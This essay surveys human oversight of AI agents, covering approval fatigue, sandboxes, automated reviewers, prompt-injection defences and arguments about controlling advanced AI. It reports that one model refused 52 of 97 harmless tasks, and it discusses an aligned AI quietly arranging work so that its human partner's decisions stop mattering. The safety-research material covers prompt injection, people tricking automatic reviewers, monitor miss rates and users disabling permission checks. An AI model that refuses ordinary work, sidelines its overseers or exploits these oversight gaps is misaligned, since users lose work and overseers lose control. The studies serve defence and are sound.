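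Waiting for advice had seemed a safe default action because designers judged it one car at a time. A single car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can hold up an ambulance. Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo's main remedy was a way to tell its whole fleet that an area has lost power, rather than a larger staff. Cars at dark lights now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. This works well when the cases share a cause, just as a single switch works well for heaters in rooms that always get cold together. But one wrong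 message would mislead every car in the area, and junctions still differ. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of them that evening.

Even a prompt answer from a person can be wrong. The Markey report cites a finding by accident investigators that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### Approving without reading

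Users of AI coding agents are in a position much like that of Waymo's assistants. These agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask permission before running any command that could change something, and users seldom refuse. *How we contain Claude across products*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

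A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to see how people respond to a harmful one. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and at some point saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

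An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands it let through, so their review added very little to the automatic check.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also testing a feature of its own product. Even so, people would have to be several times as careful in real work to catch most dangerous commands.

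Evidence from real projects suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

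A prompt can also fail because it gives the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the finished code, so reviewing the code later would miss them.

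### When more questions make a system less safe

If people pay less attention with each prompt, asking them about harmless actions makes them more likely to miss a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% by the 45th review, and it never drops below 20%.

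When the agent referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. Referring even fewer let more dangerous actions through, because the agent carried out more of them without asking. An attacker could deliberately overload the reviewer by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones.

Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The decline in Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that attention falls, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on, far from the perfect start in the simulation. Reviewers like them would need not only fewer questions but also clearer prompts or decisions they are better able to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests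 that they do think about larger decisions. Some of the rejected plans may only reflect a preference for another approach.

Users who tire of frequent permission prompts may remove the restriction that the prompts enforce. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, the agent can take more actions than its designers intended.

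### A fenced working area

Developers have had more success reducing how often agents need to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a "sandbox", a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Within these limits, the agent can change files in the project's folder and connect to approved servers without asking. It needs permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%.

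The sandbox works like the fence around an industrial robot. It limits the damage any command can do, so people don't have to pick out a few harmful commands from thousands of harmless ones. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox.

OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, combined a sandbox with automatic review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use:

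| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left it with the automatic reviewer's approval | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone. The user now has time to think about three questions, but never sees the 713 actions that the reviewer approved. In tests with invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%, so roughly one in ten would have gone ahead without a person checking it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people have tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and that it cannot see what happens inside the sandbox.

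### Which decisions need a person

The number of AI systems can grow much faster than the number of people who supervise them. If each system refers a fixed share of its actions to human supervisors, ten times as many systems produce ten times as many questions. The supervisors must then grow tenfold in number or spend a tenth of the time on each question. Some people conclude from Ashby's law that human attention will become the bottleneck, even if every system asks honestly and obeys every answer.

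At the referral rate in OpenAI's sample, someone who can carefully consider 30 questions a day could supervise 100,000 actions each day. To supervise a million, the same person would need a system that refers only three actions in 100,000.

The usual reply is that only important decisions need to reach a person. OpenAI follows the principle that "low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless" and that riskier ones should stop for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement. The agent can read files and edit the project without review, an automatic reviewer judges riskier actions, and a person gets involved after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

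This reply is consistent with Ashby's law, because the number of situations that require different answers from the supervisor need not grow in proportion to the number of actions. For example, the director of a company does not approve every small purchase.

But someone or something has to decide which decisions are important, and a mistake there can mean that a person never reviews a dangerous action. The standard is also open to dispute. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It considered 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 safe as the pragmatic one.

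An important problem can also be visible only across many requests. During the San Francisco power cut, each request concerned one car at one junction. The most important decision was whether to take the fleet off the streets, and Waymo made it almost an hour after requests began to surge. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights.

Supervisors also have to stay able to judge the few cases they get. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with the right expertise, moving them between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether they notice. Bainbridge would have doubted the last idea, because she warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted, and afterwards which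 ones were, might avoid this.

None of these measures helps if the system makes decisions that people can't evaluate. Bainbridge described this problem in plants where computers had taken over because human judgement was not good enough. Operators who could not make the decisions themselves had no good basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's, and she called their task "impossible". Speed can also make the task impossible. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built.

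## What do action limits cost AI agents in measured tests?

If people miss most of the dangerous commands an AI agent proposes, a developer can block those commands instead. This makes the agent less useful when one of them is the right thing to do. Researchers have measured this loss mainly in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent reads. For example, an agent looking up a price on a web page may find an instruction there to send money.

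Tests of action limits usually report a completion rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, and an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which it does what the attacker wanted. The limits tested can reduce the number of actions, leave a gap in what they cover, or reduce their expressive power, which is how much a single action can do depending on what the agent fills in. A command line has much more expressive power than a button that sends a fixed reminder.

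### Picking from a fixed list

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict limit called the "action-selector" pattern. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the action's output. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password or payment settings. Instructions hidden in the order data can't influence the model, because that data never reaches it.

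The chatbot fails when a customer makes a reasonable request that its designers didn't think of. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an assistant that tidies a user's files. With a fixed list of commands, most of the work shifts to whoever writes the commands, and the assistant can no longer use the model's ability to find files from a vague description. With a full command line, the assistant could do every job but might also accidentally delete many files, even without an attack. These are arguments from case studies, without completion rates. The pattern also reduces the number, coverage and expressive power of the actions together, so we can't tell from these cases which reduction does the most harm.

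A related defence, the tool filter, has been easier to measure. Before starting a task, the model chooses the tools it expects to need and loses access to the rest. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 tasks in which some necessary steps become apparent only along the way. For instance, a checkout page may ask the buyer to log in with a code sent by email, but an agent that expected only to shop will already have given up its email tool. With the model GPT-4o, the filter cut attack success from 37.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut task completion from 53.3% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues found that the filter usually blocked tools that later steps required, so the agent could not finish the task.

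All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to change its plan, compared with only 6 of 97 in AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these studies use. Restricting an agent to a fixed plan therefore appears to reduce performance only slightly on AgentDojo but severely on AgentDyn. Most real jobs probably fall between the two.

### Limiting what untrusted data can influence

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the list of tools alone and restricts what can affect their use. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

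1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a program that carries out the request.
2. A second model reads the emails, web pages and other untrusted data. It can summarise them or extract an address, but it can't use tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules about data, such as a ban on sending private information to outsiders.

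The data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. Under CaMeL, Ashby's butler would have to write down which drink to serve each guest before the doorbell rang. He could serve every guest on his list, but an unexpected guest would get nothing, even if the right drink were in the cellar. CaMeL leaves the number of tools unchanged, but the plan may not cover every situation in which they are needed.

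Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists. They adapted AgentDojo's tasks for these teams and did not turn on CaMeL's optional data rules.

| Model | Completion, without → with CaMeL | Attack success, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
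| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. Most failures arose because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data. The two strongest models lost the least, presumably because their programs allowed for more of what might happen.

They also had the least to gain from CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without it, so adding CaMeL lowered the model's completion rate by 13 points and prevented no additional attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted to their targets in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance in the same way.

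The few remaining attacks succeeded because untrusted text from one agent became part of another agent's instructions, so the team exceeded its limits even though each agent stayed within its own. An extension that keeps instructions and data apart between agents stopped every attack on all five models, but it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's to 24.7%.

Other tests of CaMeL give very different completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that switching on the data rules reduced completion to 18 of 48 tasks for both models tested, because the rules made many tasks impossible. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. The loss in completed tasks depends on the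 model, how strict the rules are and how predictable the tasks are, so a single figure for CaMeL would be misleading.

Some defences reduce task completion much less. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that enforces security at the boundary between an agent and the system it acts on. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while task completion was 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, completion without an attack was 51.7%, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it was 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, a gap that testing only on harmless tasks would not have shown.

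### Allowing only what the task needs

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the rights its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to the tools an agent can see, whether the current step calls for a tool, the details of each call, the data returned, and the authority one agent passes to another. Models don't reliably follow the principle on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), most of the eleven models tested sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and did so more often after a tool had failed.

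*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces the principle with rules about which tools an agent may call and what arguments, or inputs, it may give them. A rule might let an agent send chat messages, but only to Alice. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the work proceeds. A separate program compares each revision with the old rules. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion, and only 6% of revisions needed approval.

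Agents using GPT-4o with Progent completed only 6.7% of the less predictable tasks in AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that errors in the rules built up over long jobs until the rules blocked nearly every useful tool.

An attack success rate depends partly on whether the attack deceives the agent, so the rate can be low even when a defence would allow harmful actions. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tested which of 3,551 possible tool calls defences would allow across AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In one task, a landlord raises the rent and the agent has to update a standing payment. The correct call changes payment 7, but a call to the same tool could redirect payment 6 to a stranger.

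A list of exactly the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, left 99 of 609 attacks possible. A second list, which allowed the same tools but also limited their arguments to exactly the right ones, left one attack possible. Sharma and colleagues wrote the second list from the answer key, which no real defence has, and even that list allowed every necessary call in only 71 of 92 tasks.

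They measured five real defences in the same way, with the model Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

| Defence | Attacks left possible | Completion, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| Progent | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% |

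An attack counts as possible here if the defence would allow every call the attack needs, whether or not an agent would make those calls. The table shows no fixed trade-off between safety and task completion. AC4A, which writes its permissions once at the start of each task, left more attacks possible than Progent and also prevented far more tasks from being completed. Small differences between defences mean little because results for the same defence vary somewhat when the test is repeated.

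Blocking one necessary call can make a whole task fail. On average, CaMeL allowed 70% of the calls that a task required, but it allowed all of them in only 37 of 92 tasks. A designer who looks only at the share of calls blocked will therefore underestimate how often long tasks fail.

The easiest way to stop every attack is to block every action. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two pairs of defences on 30 malicious and 20 harmless scenarios. One pair combined a warning to the model with a filter for suspicious words. The other required a recorded confirmation for risky tools and strictly limited their arguments, which reduced expressive power without changing the number of tools. Both pairs stopped every attack, but the first also blocked every harmless action, while the second allowed all 20. The test was small and Yin built it, but the second pair also did fairly well on AgentDojo's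 banking tasks, where attack success fell from 4.3% to 0.5% and task completion fell by 6.9 points to 79.7%.

### Choosing among fewer tools

A shorter list of tools can also make an agent more useful. The model has to read a description of each tool before choosing one. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments), and notes that tools with similar names are easy to confuse. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that a model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but only 78.2% from 640. This fits Heiner's rule that an extra action can harm an agent that sometimes picks it at the wrong time.

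In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu (2026) showed the model only one tool per step instead of 100. The method completed as many tasks as the best comparable method and used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool. These two studies come closest to testing the effect of the number of tools alone, because a good shortlist still contains the tool the model needs.

A shortlist can also leave out the tool an agent needs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested search programs that rank thousands of tools and show the model the best matches. A fixed list of five omits the correct tool whenever it ranks sixth or lower. A program that varied the length of the list found the correct tool in 16.7% of those cases, though it found slightly fewer tools overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from the variable lists, compared with 87.1% from the fixed lists.

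Stronger models may gain less from short tool lists. *InData* (2025) found that a small model's score on easy questions rose from 11.1% to 42.8% when it saw only the tools it needed, but large models did better with all 100 tools. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models chose more accurately from 5 tools than from 128, including GPT-5.4, which gained 4.7 points. But on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

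Most of these gains are weak evidence about safety, because a security limit has to keep a dangerous tool out of reach at every step. Most of the methods hide a tool for one step and can show it again at the next, so the agent can still do as much over the whole job.

### One tool that does almost everything

Coding agents can work well with very few tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, a program that runs typed commands. It solves more than 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The agent software in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tools, but a model typically uses only bash and an editor, and some versions with GPT models have only a command line.

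That single tool is enough for very different jobs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives examples from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. The examples include building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code and setting up a server that publishes files to a website.

By a rough estimate, nearly all of the agent's variety is in what it types, even before counting sequences of commands. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so there are 95¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 100 characters, or about 657 bits. A choice among 128 buttons has 7 bits. The 657 bits are an upper limit, because most of those strings do nothing useful and many of the rest do the same thing.

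Limiting an agent to a single tool changes how it works. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared four models with a full set of tools and with bash alone. With bash alone, all four returned less often to files they had already edited. Nemotron-3 550B, for example, did so 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. The models also created or replaced whole files more often instead of making small changes, so a single mistake may do more damage. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that Claude and Codex responded differently to a similar restriction on the same benchmark. Both studies reduced the number of tools but barely reduced what the agents could do, and neither shows that an agent with one tool is safer.

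Rules for individual commands offer limited protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent that can only find and move files could still put a private file in a public folder. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that rules for each tool don't suit agents that operate a computer, browser or phone as a person would. A click can open a photograph or pay a bill, so a sandbox is more useful for these agents than a short list of tools.

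### Between answering and refusing

OpenAI used to train its models to choose between only two responses, answering fully or refusing, based on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two slightly different wordings, and it answered one request in full and refused the other.

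Two responses leave a gap for "dual-use" questions, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. If a response has to be both safe and useful, a simplified outcome table looks like this:

| Request | Full answer | Refusal with alternatives | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | yes | no | no |
| Dual-use | no | no | yes |
| Clearly malicious | no | yes | no |

OpenAI's newer method, "safe completions", fills the gap. It trains the model to answer fully, to give general information without the dangerous details, or to decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. During training, each response gets a score of

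r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe response scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores little because it helps nobody.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new, and asked people to compare their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 87% of the old model's answers safe and 90% of the new model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and the rest were ties. An automatic grader applying OpenAI's policy scored the new model slightly lower on malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious.

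A comparison of o3 with GPT-5, which uses the new method, showed a similar pattern. On prompts about dangerous biology, a grading model judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

The experiment mainly tests coverage. Both models could already write any text, so their expressive power did not change, but one learned to use a kind of answer that suits dual-use questions. The new scoring rule may account for some of the improvement, since it also rewards better refusals.

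A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), also tries to make refusals more useful. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but shapes the response to include an explanation and constructive alternatives. Models still refuse too much in some settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of their 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Handling dual-use questions better doesn't help when a model mistakes an ordinary request for a dangerous one.

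## Does the law argue for or against restricting AI?

Ashby's law can seem to argue both for and against restricting an AI system because there are two regulators. The AI regulates something in the world, and people regulate the AI. For example, a model that refuses every request is useless but very easy to supervise.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its pharmacy stocked. The agent has to deal with late deliveries and flu outbreaks, and the pharmacists have to deal with any mistakes the agent makes, such as ordering the wrong drug or far too much of the right one.

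| | The agent stocks the pharmacy | The pharmacists supervise the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | Late deliveries, recalls, outbreaks | The agent's orders |
| Actions | The agent's orders | Approve, cancel, switch the agent off |
| Acceptable outcomes | Patients get the medicine they need | No dangerous or ruinous purchase |

The agent's orders are actions in one column and disturbances in the other. In the simple form of the law, which assumes that no action leads to the same outcome twice, their variety therefore appears with opposite signs:

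V(stock levels) ≥ V(events) − V(orders)

V(purchases) ≥ V(orders) − V(pharmacists' responses).

If the agent can order any of 1,000 drugs from any of 50 suppliers, it has 50,000 possible orders, or 15.6 bits. If the hospital allows only three suppliers, it has 3,000, or 11.6 bits. The restriction raises the lower limit on the variety of stock levels by 4 bits and reduces the limit on the variety of purchases by the same amount, as long as both limits stay above zero. The law doesn't show which change matters more, because that depends on whether an empty shelf or a bad purchase is the greater risk to the hospital.

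The real effects could be much smaller than 4 bits. If the 50 suppliers sell the same products, losing 47 of them does no harm until the other three run out at once. Losing the 47 also saves the pharmacists little work if they never cared where the drugs came from.

People easily confuse the two problems. A commenter on *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong about people and AI sharing control, asked why Ashby's law should limit human control over more capable systems. The explanations the commenter had found were about what a system needs to stay stable in complex surroundings. A respondent answered that those explanations used the law differently. In the intended use, advanced AIs are the disturbances, and people need enough capacity to protect their own thinking from the effects. The respondent compared this to Ashby's view that a species survives by keeping disturbances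 away from its genes.

### The argument that nobody can control advanced AI

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, applies the law to both problems at once. His argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and goes roughly like this:

1. The real world confronts a superintelligence with almost endless possibilities.
2. To keep things safe, it needs enough variety to respond to them, so it must be able to create new knowledge.
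3. Nobody can limit what it creates without taking away variety that it needs.
4. Control also requires a model of the system under control, and people can't model a superintelligence.

A hospital facing an unknown disease would want an agent that could devise a new treatment, but its doctors might not be able to tell whether the treatment would cure patients or poison them. Restricting the agent to tested treatments would protect patients from a poison but also deny them a new cure.

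However, Ashby's theorem doesn't support the argument in general. The second step relies on the popular form of the law, which fails whenever one action works in many situations. The third assumes that safety depends on all of the system's variety, but a shield can block harmful actions and leave enough others to keep the system safe. The fourth relies on the good regulator theorem, under which even a constant response counts as a model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that supervisors must understand what they supervise.

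Yampolskiy also considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and demands complete certainty that it is safe and under control. He argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, though he accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. His argument may be a good reason not to build such a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that restrictions fail to reduce the risk from less capable systems.

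In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under the strictest control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. With a little more freedom, it pulls over onto the shoulder. With more still, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. With complete freedom, it stops at a gym without being asked because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy uses the example to argue that people must give up control to gain safety. But the car that pulls over is safer than the one that stops on the highway, and it still does what the passenger asked. He replies that such compromises guarantee neither safety nor control.

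He does think that trading some capability for some control could produce a useful system with limited risk, which is close to an argument for restriction. But he also reports general agreement that limits on what a superintelligence can do are temporary measures at best. Ashby's law can't be used to determine whether such limits would last, because it takes the set of actions as given. A system that can get around its list of permitted actions has other actions available that aren't on the list.

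*Limits to Control*, an outline of a research field of that name, sets out a related argument about AI that maintains itself and keeps learning new functions without needing people. To control such a system, people would have to detect, model and correct its effects on the world well enough to keep conditions survivable for humans for hundreds of years. Researchers in the field hope to prove that this is impossible.

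The long time span strengthens this position. Even if control had only a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of it failing within 500 years would be about 39%. But an AI with fixed abilities that depends on people for electricity and repairs doesn't meet the outline's definition of "fully autonomous". A proof of impossibility would therefore be a reason to keep AI systems restricted and dependent on people.

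### What supervisors have to recognise

The pharmacists have only three responses to 50,000 possible orders. By the simple formula, they could not reduce the variety of purchases below about 14 bits, but they only need to prevent dangerous and ruinous purchases. They can cancel any order, whatever it is for, so "approve" and "cancel" provide coverage and would still do so if the agent had a billion possible orders.

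In general, supervisors don't need to match an AI's variety if they only have to block one class of outcomes, but they do have to recognise that class, which can be hard. A rule that cancels any order above 5,000 dollars is easy to apply, but it would miss a hundred orders of 4,999 dollars each. Similarly, two drugs that are safe separately may be deadly together, and the power to cancel orders doesn't help pharmacists who can't tell which ones are dangerous.

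Recognising the danger isn't enough either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds the skill and willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination when several people share the job. For example, a night pharmacist might notice a suspicious order but assume a colleague has already checked it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to undo an action may fail if the agent has done something irreversible. Cancelling an order can itself harm a patient who urgently needs the drug.

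*The CASE Framework* cites a proposal that machines handle most of the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the results. It also cites an argument that occasional audits can't be the only check on agents that choose how to do a task. Software that screened the pharmacy's orders would have to be able to recognize an unusual one.

Some barriers work even if nobody recognises the danger. *Controlling AGI Risk* proposes limiting what AI can sense, what it can do and what the objects around it make possible. Nobody can drop a chair off a roof if it is bolted to the floor. A hospital could keep its most dangerous drugs in a cabinet that only opens with a metal key. The post concedes that altering every object in this way isn't practical or affordable, but a hospital can lock its own cabinet whether or not anyone else does the same.

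### How much information reaches people

The exchange under *The Queen's Dilemma* relied on Ashby's claim that a regulator can't regulate more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. At Ashby's figure of 10 bits per word, someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in 2,400 bits a minute. A group of agents that writes a million words a minute produces 10 million bits a minute, more than 4,000 times as much. If every word needed its own correction, one reader could correct only a tiny fraction of them.

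A supervisor who only decides each minute whether to stop the agents needs one bit of information a minute, so the limit on human capacity doesn't make supervision impossible. But something has to reduce a million words to that one bit without losing a warning, and at this speed it will probably be another AI. Supervision then depends on the capacity of the whole chain, including the step where a summary might leave out the one important sentence.

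An AI can also take its partner's limits into account. *The Queen's Dilemma* imagines a chess team in which a human moves the queen and an AI moves the other pieces. If the AI knows that its partner is the weaker player, it may arrange the game so that the queen's moves hardly matter. The post suggests that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that really pursues human goals, might come to restrict human agency in this way. The pharmacy's agent might similarly learn that the pharmacists answer slowly, and plan ahead so that it rarely has to ask them anything. This would keep the shelves fuller, but it would also leave the pharmacists with fewer and fewer decisions to make.

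### Control as the ability to reach goals

Whether this is a loss of control depends on the person's goals. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a chess player who only wants to win is in control as long as the team keeps winning, but one who also wants to decide how the game goes has lost control, even if the team wins every time.

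They give four conditions for control. People, or an organisation, must be able to set and change their goals, have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, have requisite variety, and rely on parts whose goals fit well enough with their own. A hospital might restrict its agent so tightly that the agent never makes a bad purchase, and still lose control in this sense because the hospital runs out of insulin.

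On this account, the regulator is the hospital, and its own agent is part of its equipment. The agent adds to the hospital's variety if it pursues the hospital's goals. Chin and colleagues warn that making sure it does so usually narrows what it will do. They compare the problem to a delivery company deciding how much freedom to give its drivers. Drivers with more freedom can find a way round a closed road, but they also have more chances to do things the company doesn't want.

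An institution's environment includes other people's AI. For example, courts may receive fake evidence that is easy to generate and hard to check. Restricting a court's own software doesn't reduce the amount of fake evidence and may make it harder to detect. Chin and colleagues also describe how an online archive dealt with a flood of low-quality computer-science papers. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. In Ashby's terms, the archive blocked some of the disturbances and left its own responses unchanged.

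People can also lose control when an AI replaces other ways of dealing with unusual cases. The payments company Klarna introduced a customer-service assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It settled routine questions in less than two minutes, while human staff took eleven. Klarna cut its workforce, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring again. The assistant added to the company's variety as long as Klarna kept the people it couldn't replace. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility gradually and keeping a way to take it back.

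Their account of requisite variety wrongly requires a system's variety to match its environment's, which is a common mistake. Their definition of control is more useful, because anyone applying it has to say whose goals they mean before counting anything. But the definition doesn't determine how tightly to restrict an agent. The hospital still has to compare the purchases a restriction would prevent with the shortages it would cause.

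### Limiting the number of steps

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without human intervention. Developers would give a regulator a list of the agent's permitted actions, a maximum number of consecutive steps, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached the maximum before finishing its task could consult a person. The regulator could allow T steps if there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carried a very low risk.

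Osogami is concerned with the risk of human extinction or another irreversible global catastrophe. In his proposal, the disturbances are harmful combinations of actions that are each harmless in normal conditions. He argues that nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list everything that might cause a catastrophe, but developers can list and count an agent's actions. The limit also rules out many combinations. An agent with 20 actions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five steps, but about 10 trillion of ten steps. Osogami thinks that allowing longer sequences leaves more room for dangerous ones, though he doesn't think every longer sequence is more dangerous.

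The weak point is the inference from sequences of T − 1 steps to sequences of T steps. Someone who tries every five-digit number on a safe with a six-digit code will never open it, but those failures aren't evidence that every six-digit number would fail too. A harmful plan may also have no visible effect until its last step. Tests of shorter sequences will give some warning if harm usually builds up gradually, but the length of a sequence doesn't show whether harm builds up that way.

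The limit also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that runs a script may carry out thousands of operations with one command. Osogami would solve this by withholding approval from agents whose actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure each is safe. On a strict reading, that would exclude coding agents with an unrestricted command line, so his proposal would limit how much each action can do as well as the number of actions.

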